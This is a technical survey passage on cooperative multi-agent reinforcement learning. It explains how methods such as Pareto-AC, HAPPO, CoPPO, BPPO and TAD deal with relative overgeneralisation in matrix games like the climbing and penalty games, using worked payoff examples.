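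An independent learner can't tell whether a bad reward came from its partner or from chance. *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* calls this distinction one of the main difficulties in games with random outcomes. FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) takes into account how often an action produces its highest reward, as well as how high that reward is. It solved over 99% of trials in both deterministic games that Matignon and colleagues tested, and it can tell the partner's effect from chance in some games with random rewards. The method works only in repeated games with a single state, and strong noise can still make it fail.

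Leniency addresses this problem by starting with optimistic updates and later returning to averages. Wei and Luke compared their lenient algorithm with five others across repeated and multi-step games, and it ranked in the top group more often than any of them. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied leniency to deep Q-learning by storing the temperatures that control it alongside past experience. In an object-carrying task with random rewards, lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the optimal policy.

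However, the agents need to become less optimistic while they are still trying alternatives. If lucky draws have already led both agents to B, returning to averages corrects B's value from 14 to 7 but doesn't bring the team to A, because agent 1 would still get -30 for playing A while its partner plays B.

Another possible remedy is to average out the noise before applying optimism. *Weighted Double Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Cooperative Environments* (2018) trains a network to predict the average reward for each state and action. If that action is only the agent's own, the average also includes the partners' mistakes, so relative overgeneralisation returns. The method therefore makes the reward network lenient early in training.

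A critic that takes all agents' actions as input could separate the two causes. It could learn that (B, B) is worth 7 on average and (A, A) is worth 11. The actor could then be optimistic only about which action its partner will choose. MAPPO's state-value critic can't do this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can lead OptiMAPPO to a suboptimal result. They suggest adjusting $\eta$ during training but have not tested this.

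### Reducing the optimism during training

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (April 2026) uses a schedule of this kind for planning in tasks where each agent has limited memory and sees only part of the situation. The agents update their policies one at a time. They start with a risk-seeking objective, reduce $\beta$ steadily to zero and then continue with the ordinary expected return. Optimism therefore helps to choose the starting point for ordinary planning, and the final policy doesn't have to be risk-seeking.

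The paper illustrates this with a two-action game that gives a reward of 2 if both agents choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and -10 if they differ. Each agent initially chooses the first action 90% of the time. Ordinary best replies lead to the reward of 2. With risk-seeking best replies, the first agent to update switches to the second action and the other follows, so they receive 6. The payoffs imply that this switch happens once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.55.

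The second ingredient is conservatism, which mixes each new policy with the old one. Without it, policies become deterministic after the first round of updates. If its partner never tries the better action, a risk-seeking agent has no basis for optimism and chooses the same reply as an ordinary agent.

Tests that removed one or both ingredients support this account. In a box-pushing task over 100 steps, the full method earned 2,352, while no reduced version earned more than 771. In the two-door tiger task, also over 100 steps, the full method earned 120, conservatism alone earned 92, and both versions without conservatism earned -200. But in a task with recycling robots, every version came within 1% of the full method.

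These comparisons use settings chosen for the full method, which may put the reduced versions at a disadvantage. Each score is also the best from five starting policies, so the scores don't show how often a single run succeeds. The method needs the task's exact probabilities and rewards, whereas the actor-critic methods learn from experience. Its guarantee is still only local, because planning converges to a policy that no agent can improve alone.

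*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng et al., 2026) has agents negotiate their policies instead of relying on optimism, and proves that this avoids relative overgeneralisation under a form of policy iteration that rewards randomness. For optimistic actor-critic methods, the most useful next experiment would compare clipping with risk-seeking weights on a multi-step task with random rewards and a known optimum, using the same critic and exploration schedule for both.

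## Judging each action by the partners' best reply

Pareto Actor-Critic (Pareto-AC) judges each of an agent's actions by the return it would earn if the partners gave their best reply. In the climbing game, this makes A worth 11 to both agents, whatever their partners currently do. The critic takes joint actions as input, so unlike clipping, the method can average out random rewards and still be optimistic about partners. However, it has to search through all the partners' possible actions, and it assumes that the same outcome is best for every agent.

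Figures for the matrix games and the small worked examples come directly from the payoffs unless the text names a source.

### The no-conflict assumption

Christianos and colleagues designed Pareto-AC for no-conflict games, where all agents agree on the best joint policies:

$$\arg\max_\pi U_i(\pi) = \arg\max_\pi U_j(\pi) \quad \text{for all agents } i, j,$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return. In the stag hunt, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out, both hunters like (A, A) best but disagree about what comes second.

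When agent $i$ learns, the algorithm replaces its partners' real policies with the ones that would suit agent $i$ best:

$$\pi_{-i}^+ \in \arg\max_{\pi_{-i}} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

This changes the value of each action as follows:

| | Against a uniformly random partner | With the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, either agent: A, B | 2, 2.5 | 4, 3 |
| Climbing, agent 1: A, B, C | -6.33, -7.67, 3.67 | 11, 7, 6 |
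| Climbing, agent 2: A, B, C | -6.33, -5.67, 1.67 | 11, 7, 5 |
| Penalty at k = -100, either agent: A, B, C | -30, 0.67, -30 | 10, 2, 10 |

Some of these replies are unrealistic. In the stag hunt, B is worth 3 only if the partner plays A and receives 0, when playing B would have given it 2. This does no harm, because no reply can make an action worth more than the best outcome in the game, and in a no-conflict game that outcome is also best for the partners.

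The values in the last column don't depend on the partners' current policies, so each agent in effect faces a single-agent problem. With uniform policies, agent 1's average value in the climbing game is 8, and its advantages are 3 for A, -1 for B and -2 for C. A's advantage stays positive until agent 1 always plays A. If the critic is accurate, both agents therefore reach (A, A) from any starting policies that give every action nonzero probability. Such policies no longer converge to the safe equilibrium (B, B), however large the penalty is.

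### How training works

Each agent's actor minimises this loss:

$$L(\phi_i) = -\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i,\; a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}^+}\Bigl[\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\bigl(Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - V_i(s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the usual actor-critic loss except that the partners' actions come from $\pi_{-i}^+$. $V_i(s)$ is the value of the state when agent $i$ follows its own policy and the partners reply in the best way. Training repeats these steps:

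1. All agents act, each sampling from its current policy, and the algorithm records the joint actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded step, the algorithm keeps agent $i$'s action and searches the critic for the partner actions that give it the highest value.
3. The critic moves its value for the joint action that the team really took towards a target.
4. The actor makes agent $i$'s action more or less likely, using the value of that action with the best reply found by the search.

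With one-step targets, the target in the third step is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s_{t+1}, a_{i,t+1}, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{i,t+1}$ comes from agent $i$'s own policy. The reward is the one the team received, so optimism about partners starts only with the next step.

Suppose agent 1 plays A in the climbing game, agent 2 plays B, and the team receives -30. The critic correctly records -30 for (A, B). For the actor's update, the algorithm pairs A with agent 2's best reply, which is also A, so the advantage is 11 - 8 = 3. Agent 1 becomes more likely to play A even though this attempt at cooperation failed. In MAPPO, the same event has an advantage of -26.56.

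Pareto-AC is on-policy for the learning agent but off-policy for the team. Agent $i$'s own actions come from its current policy, as in MAA2C. But the critic estimates values as if the partners always gave the best reply, which they often don't do in the training data. The critic can therefore lack the data it needs. For example, if the partners never help to push a boulder, the team never visits the states that follow a successful push, and the critic has to estimate their value without any data from those states.

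The critic also has to learn that (A, A) is worth 11. This is easy at the start of the climbing game, when uniform policies produce that joint action about once in nine rounds, but much harder once the agents have nearly stopped playing A. Pareto-AC removes the bias against a good joint action, but the agents have to try that joint action first. The bonus for random behaviour early in training presumably helps them do so.

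The critic averages rewards separately for each joint action, so lucky rewards distort its estimates less than those of optimistic learners that see only their own actions. Its estimates also include the effect of actuators that sometimes slip after an agent has chosen its action. At k = -100 in the penalty game, the critic would correctly rate (B, B) above the two optima once this noise exceeded 11.5%. It would not account for a partner that keeps choosing the wrong action, because the best reply never includes one.

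### How far ahead the critic should look

The maximum in the critic's target can inflate values in long tasks, as in optimistic deep Q-learning. Christianos and colleagues tested this by varying the number of real rewards in the target before the critic's estimate takes over:

$$y_t = \sum_{l=0}^{N-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^N \max_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s_{t+N}, a_{i,t+N}, a_{-i}).$$

With one-step targets the critic overestimated the returns. With longer targets it did not.

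Longer targets bring back some of the original problem, because the later rewards they include depend on what the partners actually did. This effect doesn't appear in the matrix games. Suppose an agent can stay away from a boulder for a reward of 1, or walk up to it and push on the next step. Pushing gives 10 if the partner joins in and -10 if it doesn't. Without discounting, a one-step target gives walking up a value of 10. A two-step target uses the actual outcome of the push, so walking up beats staying away only if the partner joins in more than 55% of the time.

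This effect may be temporary. When the agents are beside the boulder, the partner's update is also based on the best reply to pushing, so the partner becomes more likely to push. Real outcomes therefore improve as long as the agents keep going there. The number of steps has to balance inflated values against renewed caution, and it probably has to be tuned for each task.

Hidden information is another reason not to rely on one-step targets. The search uses all of the critic's input, so it may choose a reply that a partner couldn't choose from its own observations. Suppose agent 1 knows which of two doors hides a prize and can signal this to agent 2, which reduces the team's reward by 1. Agent 2 must then open a door, and the team receives 10 if it is the right one and -20 if it is the wrong one. If the critic's input includes the prize's location, the best reply is always to open the right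 door. Agent 1's one-step value is therefore 10 without the signal and 9 with it, so it learns to stay silent. Agent 2 then has to guess, and the team averages -5 when it could have earned 9 with the signal. A two-step target would include the actual result of agent 2's guess.

### Results in matrix games and grid worlds

Christianos and colleagues report that Pareto-AC reached higher returns than seven established algorithms across a varied set of games, with five seeds per method. In the 21 two-action no-conflict games, it converged to the Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Only the three that resemble the stag hunt are much of a test for relative overgeneralisation, since MAA2C and independent Q-learning could already solve the rest.

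The climbing game is a better test. Pareto-AC found the optimum with two agents and with three, while MAPPO and MAA2C failed in both versions. Its success in the penalty game at k = -100 tells us less about escaping the safe equilibrium, because MAPPO and MAA2C also succeeded there in this set of experiments, though not in others. (The text of the paper names the wrong cells as the optima of the penalty game. Its payoff matrix has them at (A, C) and (C, A), as here.)

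The larger tests were Boulder Push and Level-Based Foraging with a penalty for failed attempts. In both, assuming that partners give their best reply removes an agent's immediate reason for caution, because the actor's update no longer counts the penalty for a lone attempt. Pareto-AC's higher returns are good evidence that the idea works beyond a single payoff table.

Albrecht and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons in their book, with new learning curves. In the climbing game, Pareto-AC reached (A, A), while A2C with a centralised critic reached only (B, B). In a 5-by-5 foraging grid with an item that two agents always had to collect together, A2C quickly learned to leave the item alone, while Pareto-AC eventually learned to collect it. Training ran to about 140 million steps. The book shares two authors with the original paper, so this is not an independent replication.

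The slow progress may be partly due to the method. If the best reply is always available, an agent loses little by waiting for the next step. For example, an agent standing beside the food might forage 20% of the time and otherwise wait, with a discount of 0.99. With a partner that always gives the best reply, foraging now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.95. The update favours foraging, but the margin is small enough for errors in the critic to hide it. In the climbing game, which has only one round, A leads by 4 points.

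### Friend-Q learning and tied optima

The idea of assuming helpful partners is much older than Pareto-AC. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, introduced Friend-Q learning, in which each agent learns values for joint actions and treats the others as friends who will help it get the highest one. Its update is

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')\Bigr),$$

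where $a'$ is a joint action. The agent then plays its own part of the joint action with the highest value. Pareto-AC takes the maximum over the partners' actions only and learns a separate policy for the agent's own.

Friend-Q solves the climbing game because only one joint action has the highest payoff, 11. The penalty game has two optimal joint actions, and nothing in the method makes both agents choose the same one. If each agent breaks the tie at random, half of the teams receive k, which is consistent with the miscoordination that Christianos and colleagues observed.

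Other experiments show the same weakness. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) uses a grid game in which two agents have to pass each other without colliding. Agents that assumed a friendly partner when planning sometimes collided and averaged 45.7 each, while agents that computed an equilibrium got 82.8.

In *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014), Friend-Q played a three-action game in which every action earns an agent its maximum reward of 1 if the partner cooperates, so all three actions tie. In 100 runs, Friend-Q reached the game's pure equilibrium 60% of the time and otherwise oscillated or ended at a strategy that was not an equilibrium.

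It is less obvious why Pareto-AC avoids the clash. With an accurate critic, A and C have the same value in the penalty game, so the updates favour them equally. Exact updates from uniform policies would leave each agent playing A half the time and C half the time, for an average reward of -45 at k = -100. Ordinary policy gradient can break the tie, because C becomes the better action for agent 2 as soon as agent 1 plays A more often than C. Pareto-AC ignores the partner's current action probabilities, so it cannot break the tie this way.

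This probably happens because the agents learn from the same experience while the critic is still inaccurate. Suppose the critic's values start at 0 and move a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If the team has played (A, C) ten times and (C, A) five times, their values are 6.5 and 4.1. Agent 1 then gets a stronger push towards A and agent 2 a stronger push towards C, which makes (A, C) more common in the next batch. Both values eventually reach 10, but by then the policies have shifted towards (A, C), and equal values do not shift them back.

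The same early difference arises in Friend-Q, but Friend-Q has no policy that could preserve it. It chooses actions from the current values, so once these have converged, its choice depends on tiny errors in each agent's estimates. On this account, Pareto-AC breaks ties through its training history, not through its objective. Tie-breaking could then fail if the critic learned much faster than the actors, or if a large bonus for randomness stayed in place and pulled the policies back towards an even mixture. Varying the two learning rates in the penalty game would test this with little compute.

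### The cost of searching for the best reply

If each of $n$ agents has $m$ actions, the algorithm searches $m^{n-1}$ combinations of partner actions for every agent at every recorded step. With five actions each, this means 5 combinations for a team of two, 625 for a team of five and almost two million for a team of ten. Albrecht and colleagues call finding a tractable approximation an unresolved challenge.

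Christianos and colleagues' own answer is PACDCG, which combines Pareto-AC with a deep coordination graph. The critic no longer has a free value for every joint action. It adds up one term for each agent and one for each pair:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i f_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j).$$

For ten agents with five actions each, this takes 1,175 numbers per state instead of about 9.8 million. The algorithm can look for the best reply by passing messages between neighbours in the graph, without listing every combination. PACDCG scaled well to games with many agents, but it failed the three-agent climbing game, probably because it models only pairs of agents.

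A small example shows how pairs can mislead. Suppose three agents choose between A and B, and the shared reward depends on how many choose A:

| Agents that choose A | True reward | Best fit using pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.375 |
| 1 | 0 | -4.375 |
| 2 | -10 | -5.625 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.625 |

The last column shows the least-squares fit when all eight joint actions are equally common. The fitted critic gives its highest value to the joint action in which everyone plays B, so assuming the partners' best reply makes B look better than A for every agent. The optimism works as intended, but the critic's payoff estimates are wrong. PACDCG is therefore a reasonable choice when agents cooperate in pairs, such as two agents at one box, but risky when a task needs three or more agents to act together.

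### A 2025 extension with a learned reply

No independent replication of the matrix-game results seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but *Pareto Actor-Critic for Communication and Computation Co-Optimization* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly extends the method to federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. The agents are service providers that train different models on the same devices and compete for bandwidth.

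Each provider can raise, lower or keep each of four settings, which gives it 81 actions. A full search therefore covers 81 combinations with two providers, 6,561 with three and 531,441 with four. The memory use shows the growth clearly:

| Providers | MAPPO | Full search | Learned reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 MB | 536 MB | 496 MB |
| 3 | 498 MB | 2,132 MB | 490 MB |
| 4 | 524 MB | Out of memory | 508 MB |
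| 5 | 524 MB | Out of memory | 508 MB |

The version in the last column replaces the search with a neural network that predicts the best reply. Training favours replies to which the critic assigns high values, with a penalty for moving too far from a running average of the other agents' past behaviour. In a cooperative game, that penalty might bring back some relative overgeneralisation, because it keeps the predicted reply close to the behaviour of partners that have not yet learned to cooperate.

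With three providers and five runs per method, the full search earned a total reward of 245.3, the learned reply 237.8 and MAPPO 229.8. If the published spreads of about 24 points for the full search and MAPPO are standard deviations between runs, the full search's lead of 15.5 over MAPPO is about one standard error. In tests with different numbers of providers, the learned reply beat MAPPO by an average of 21.3%. None of these tasks has a known optimum or safe equilibrium, so the gains don't show that the method escaped a safe equilibrium.

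Tan and colleagues also prove two theorems, but neither does much for the climbing game. The first bounds the error of the learned reply by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_{-i} \,\|\, \pi_{-i}^+)},$$

where $\tilde\pi_{-i}$ is the network's prediction. The network's softmax output gives every joint action some probability. If the true best reply is a single joint action, the KL term is then infinite and the bound says nothing.

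The second theorem proves that the critic's values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, which the original paper did not prove. It assumes that every equilibrium of each stage of the game is either the best outcome for all agents or a saddle point, where an agent would gain if the others deviated. In the climbing game, the equilibrium (B, B) is neither, so the theorem can't guarantee that agents will avoid settling on a worse equilibrium in games of this kind.

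### When the agents want different things

The federated learning task also violates the no-conflict assumption. Part of each provider's reward falls as the others take on more devices and send more detailed updates. The others' best reply for that provider is therefore to take on fewer devices and send less detailed updates, which would lower their own rewards.

Judging actions by the partner's best reply can fail when two agents prefer different equilibria. Suppose each agent chooses A or B. If both play A, agent 1 receives 10 and agent 2 receives 5. If both play B, the rewards are swapped, and if their actions differ, both receive 0. Assuming the best reply, agent 1 values A at 10 and agent 2 values B at 10. Agent 1 therefore plays A and agent 2 plays B, so both get 0, although either equilibrium would have given each of them at least 5.

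The 2012 study of repeated games found a milder version of this in a grid game based on chicken, where both agents want to go through the same central square. Agents that expected the other to give way scored 42.7 each, slightly less than the 43.7 they would have got by assuming the worst.

Before using Pareto-AC with separate rewards, one should therefore check that the agents' best joint outcomes coincide. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, an update to the public software library that contains Pareto-AC, the algorithm can train on separate rewards, while COMA, VDN and QMIX need a shared reward. But a task isn't necessarily a no-conflict game just because Pareto-AC can run on it.

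For games in which the agents' interests conflict, *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) aims at correlated equilibria, in which the agents can coordinate through a shared signal. In the example above, a coin toss that both agents could see would let them settle on one of the two equilibria each time, for an average of 7.5 each.

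## Updating agents in sequence or as one joint policy

Pareto-AC changes how each agent values its own actions, but the agents still update separately. In the climbing game, a team at (B, B) loses 37 if one agent switches to A but gains 4 if both do. Several methods therefore coordinate the updates, either by having agents take turns or by training one policy over joint actions. Taking turns makes training more stable but leaves the team at (B, B). A joint policy can reach (A, A), though it may rely on information the agents don't have once they act separately.

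As before, unattributed figures for the matrix games and small worked examples come directly from the payoffs.

### What taking turns fixes

Simultaneous updates can lower the team's return even when each agent's own change looks like an improvement. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba et al., 2023) gives an example with two agents and two actions, 0 and 1. The shared reward is 2 if the agents choose different actions, 0 if both choose 0 and -1 if both choose 1. If each agent plays 0 more than 60% of the time, the best reply for each is 1. When both switch at once, they receive -1, the lowest reward in the game. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2's best reply is to keep playing 0, and the team receives 2.

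Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built HATRPO and HAPPO on this idea. Both methods rely on an identity called the advantage decomposition, which for two agents is

$$A(a_1, a_2) = A_1(a_1) + A_2(a_2 \mid a_1).$$

The first term is the marginal value of agent 1's action minus the mean payoff. The second is what agent 2's action adds once agent 1's action is fixed. In the climbing game with uniform policies, the advantage of (A, A) is 14.44, the sum of -2.89 for agent 1's choice of A and 17.33 for agent 2's choice of A in response.

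An update works as follows:

1. The agents collect a batch of data, and the critic supplies an advantage for each joint action they took.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent updates its policy with these advantages, much as in MAPPO.
4. The next agent multiplies each advantage by how much more or less likely the earlier agents have become to take their part of that joint action, and then updates its own policy.
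5. The remaining agents do the same in turn.

HATRPO limits the average KL divergence between each agent's old and new policies, while HAPPO uses PPO's simpler clip.

The reweighting gives later agents up-to-date marginal values, but these are still averages over what partners do. Suppose agent 1 makes the first climbing update described earlier, with a step size of 0.1. Its probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.30, so agent 2 counts a successful (A, A) sample as 12.9 instead of 14.44. C's lead over A in agent 2's marginal values shrinks only from 8.0 to 7.4, so agent 2 still moves towards C.

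Taking turns does help agents coordinate on one of several equally good equilibria. If both agents in the penalty game play A, the best reply for each is C. If they switch together, they move to (C, C), then back to (A, A), and receive k every time. If only agent 1 switches, the team reaches (C, A), where agent 2 cannot gain by switching.

### Why steady improvement ends at (B, B)

Kuba and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the sequential update never lowers the return. Their bound for a new joint policy $\bar\pi$ is

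$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_m \bigl[L_m - C\,\mathrm{KL}_m\bigr], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_m$ is the expected gain from agent $m$'s update, given the updates before it, and $\mathrm{KL}_m$ is the largest change in its policy in any state. An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so its best update never has a negative term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. The practical algorithms therefore replace this penalty with looser limits.

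A one-shot game has no future to discount, so $C$ is zero and each agent can switch straight to its best reply. These are the two possible paths from uniform policies in the climbing game:

| First to update | Successive changes | Expected reward after each change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 1 to C, agent 2 to B, agent 1 to B | 3.67, 6, 7 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 2 to C, agent 1 to C, agent 2 to B, agent 1 to B | 1.67, 5, 6, 7 |

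Every change raises the reward, as the theorem guarantees, and both paths end at (B, B). This is a strict equilibrium, so any change by a single agent lowers the return. An algorithm that changes one agent at a time and is guaranteed never to lower the return therefore cannot leave it.

The convergence theorem is consistent with this. With a random update order, every limit point of the idealised algorithm is a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. Zhong and colleagues later extended both results to a broader family of sequential methods, with the same limitation.

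The scores from Zhao and colleagues match this analysis. HAPPO's score of 175 in the climbing game is the return for always playing (B, B). In the penalty game, HAPPO and HATRPO both earned 50 at every penalty from -25 to -100, no better than MAPPO.

HATRPO's climbing score of 150 is an average of 6 per round. That is the reward for (C, B), but the score is averaged over runs, so an even split between (B, B) and (C, C) would also produce it. Neither (C, B) nor (C, C) is an equilibrium, so some runs apparently stopped before reaching one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes where exact updates end up if they continue indefinitely.

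HAPPO and HATRPO have advantages elsewhere. On simulated robots whose parts are separate agents, Kuba and colleagues found that both beat MAPPO, IPPO and MADDPG, and that HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. Both methods also give each agent its own policy network, which avoids the limits of full parameter sharing. The paper illustrates these limits with a game that rewards a team only if a fixed half of the agents all play one action, 0 or 1, and the other half all play the other. With ten agents and nothing in the input to tell them apart, the best shared policy has an expected reward of 1/512 of the optimum.

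HAPPO trains a separate policy for each agent, so the agents can act separately without any loss. However, Zhong and colleagues assume in their proofs that every agent sees the full state, so the proofs don't cover their experiments with agents that act on local observations.

### Coordinating the size of each step

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*, let all agents update at the same time but make each step depend on how the partners are changing. Their method, CoPPO, starts from COMA's counterfactual advantage $A_i$ and maximises the average of

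$$\min\bigl(g\,\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(g\,\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon_1,\,1+\epsilon_1)\,A_i\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\prod_{j \ne i}\rho_j,\,1-\epsilon_2,\,1+\epsilon_2\Bigr).$$

As in MAPPO, $\rho_i$ is the new probability of agent $i$'s action divided by the old one. The factor $g$ is the product of the same ratios for the partners' actions, with an inner clip that keeps the product of many ratios from becoming too noisy. If an action did badly because of partner actions that are now less likely, $g$ falls below 1 and the agent reduces its own action's probability by less. Wu and colleagues used 0.2 for $\epsilon_1$ and 0.1 for $\epsilon_2$ in their main comparisons.

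This correction is small in the climbing game. Suppose both policies were uniform when the batch began. When agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, agent 1's advantage is -24.33, and $g$ can shrink it only to -21.9. Even if $g$ took its highest value whenever agent 2 played A and its lowest otherwise, A's mean advantage would be -1.44 and C's would be 6.82, so the first batch would still push agent 1 towards C.

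Wu and colleagues tested CoPPO in a larger penalty game in which four agents each have nine actions. The team receives 50 if all four choose the same action, -50 if exactly three do and -40 otherwise. Over 100 runs of 10,000 steps, CoPPO's average reward was clearly higher than that of MAPPO, COMA and DOP, an actor-critic method whose critic combines separate values for each agent.

They explain the result by looking at near misses, where three agents agree and the fourth explores. The three should change their policies as little as possible, because the team is one action away from the optimum. CoPPO's adjusted advantages for those three agents were closer to zero than any other method's, which is good evidence that CoPPO protects an agreement that has nearly formed.

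The game has only a weak form of relative overgeneralisation. The reward for a near miss is only 10 lower than for an ordinary failure, and all nine actions are equally good. If each partner plays one particular action with probability $p$ and chooses evenly among the other eight, that action becomes the best choice once $p$ is above about 20%. Under uniform play, $p$ is 11%. The agents therefore need a modest shared preference for one action before averaging over their partners' actions reinforces it.

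One of the paper's additional games is a harder test. If all four agents choose action $i$, they receive $10i$, but if exactly three do, they receive $-10i$. All other outcomes give -40. Against uniformly random partners, each step up in $i$ lowers an action's average value by 0.3, although it raises the reward for full agreement by 10. Agents that judge actions by their average value will therefore tend towards the action with the lowest reward for full agreement.

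Wu and colleagues report that CoPPO beat the other methods in almost all of these additional games. However, a team can raise its average reward by agreeing more often on any action, so a higher average alone doesn't show that the team settled on the best action. CoPPO's policies are independent, so agents need no extra information when they act.

### Letting later agents see earlier actions

An autoregressive policy puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each one see what the earlier agents have just chosen:

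$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?*, use the permutation game to show what an autoregressive policy adds. Each of $n$ agents chooses a number from 1 to $n$, and the team receives a reward of 1 if all the numbers differ. With four agents, there are 24 optimal joint actions. Independent policies that always succeed must settle on one of them, whereas an autoregressive policy can use all 24 because each agent avoids the numbers that earlier agents chose.

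Independent agents can still solve the permutation game. Fu and colleagues note that ordinary policy gradient reaches one of the optima under mild assumptions. The game shows that autoregressive policies can represent more varied behaviour, but it has no safe action, so it can't show that they escape a safe equilibrium.

The climbing game shows how they might escape one. If agent 2 can see agent 1's choice, it can learn a separate reply to each action. Once agent 2 replies to A with A, to B with B and to C with B, agent 1's actions are worth 11, 7 and 6. Pareto-AC assigns the same values by assuming the best reply, whereas here agent 2 has learned to give it.

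Agent 2 has to learn to reply to A with A before agent 1 stops choosing A. Under exact gradient ascent from uniform policies, agent 1's probability of choosing A first falls to about a fifth. By then agent 2 has learned to reply to A well enough that A's value rises above the average, and the team reaches (A, A). An autoregressive policy should therefore solve this game if agent 2 learns its replies quickly enough.

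In practice, this may depend on how the network receives the earlier agent's action. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Backpropagation Through Agents* that a plain autoregressive version of MAPPO missed the optimum in their matrix games, but succeeded when they first converted the earlier agents' actions into longer vectors. A plausible explanation is that the original network responded too weakly to agent 1's action. Agent 2 would then have replied to every action in much the same way, and agent 1 would have been left with ordinary marginal values.

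### Backpropagation Through Agents

Li and colleagues' own method also sends information in the other direction. They argue that autoregressive methods let later agents react to earlier ones but give the earlier agents no direct feedback about those reactions. Their gradient for agent $i$ has two parts:

- The first is the usual policy gradient, which changes the probability of agent $i$'s action according to the result.
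- The second measures how a small change in agent $i$'s action would change the later agents' policies, and passes this back to agent $i$'s parameters.

The second part needs actions that vary smoothly, so the method uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation when actions are discrete. The combination with PPO, called BPPO, updates the agents in the reverse of the order in which they act.

BPPO reached the optimum in the climbing game and in the penalty game at k = -100, with five random seeds. None of MAPPO, HAPPO and plain autoregressive MAPPO solved both games. The version with longer action vectors also reached the optimum, but without backward feedback, which makes it harder to credit that feedback for BPPO's success.

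The role of the feedback is also mathematically unclear. In a one-shot game, the first part alone is the full gradient of the expected reward, because it averages over later agents' actual replies. The second part is therefore better understood as an extra training signal, and nothing in the formula ensures that it favours the optimal equilibrium.

BPPO also beat the other methods on larger tasks. Its lead was wide on a running robot controlled by six agents, where plain autoregressive MAPPO ended with a negative return. In a five-against-five football game, BPPO had the highest return, although every method's return was negative. These gains suggest that the feedback can be useful, but not that it overcomes relative overgeneralisation.

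Comparing BPPO with MAPPO or HAPPO isn't quite fair, because BPPO's later agents see earlier actions when they act. A real team would need a communication link and enough time for agents to choose one after another. In the climbing game, the link becomes unnecessary after training, since agent 2 always sees A and replies with A. But if a team had learned to mix all 24 solutions of the permutation game, it would succeed only 9.4% of the time without the link, assuming each agent kept its individual action frequencies.

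With partial observation, an earlier agent's action can also reveal what that agent saw. A later agent may rely on this information even when the policy is deterministic, and would lose it if it could not see the earlier agent's action.

### Learning a joint policy first

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces TAD, a method that first trains a single controller for the whole team and then derives a separate policy for each agent.

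They motivate this with a theorem that, in some tasks, independent policies trained by policy gradient converge to a suboptimal joint policy from a region of starting points if the learning rate is small enough. A second theorem gives a similar result for methods that split a team value into individual values, even if they can represent every payoff table. Their example for policy gradient is a matrix game that pays 10, 5 or 1 when the agents choose the same action and -30 when they don't. If both agents shift together from the equilibrium worth 5 towards the best one, the expected reward falls at first, as it does between (B, B) and (A, A) in the climbing game.

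The theorem shows that traps exist, but not that typical starting points lead to them. In this game, the three actions average -16.7, -18.3 and -19.7 against a uniform partner, so agents that start from uniform policies move towards the optimum. The second theorem also does not mean that value-splitting methods always fail. QPLEX, which Ye and colleagues count among these methods, solved the two-agent climbing game in the tests by Christianos and colleagues.

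TAD's transformation turns each joint decision into a series of single decisions. In the climbing game, one controller picks agent 1's row, then agent 2's column knowing the row, and only then receives the reward. With $n$ agents, the discount for each single decision becomes $\gamma^{1/n}$, so a full round has the original discount.

The controller chooses among only a few actions at a time, but it must handle many more situations. With ten agents and five actions each, every state of the environment becomes about 2.4 million states, one for each possible list of earlier choices, so a neural network must generalise across them.

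Ye and colleagues prove that a single-agent algorithm guaranteed to find the optimum keeps that guarantee when TAD applies it to a team that sees the full state. This guarantee is stronger than HAPPO's because it covers the best joint policy, not just some equilibrium. Their PPO-based version also significantly outperformed other methods on a large set of StarCraft and football tasks.

The second stage, distillation, trains the separate policies to copy the controller. When every agent sees the full state and the controller is deterministic, each agent can work out the whole joint action and play its own part. In the climbing game, distilling the controller produces two agents that always play A.

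A stochastic controller is harder to copy. In the penalty game, it might choose (A, C) half the time and (C, A) the other half, earning 10 every round. Agents that copied these frequencies independently would receive k half the time. Restricting the controller to one optimum before distillation avoids this.

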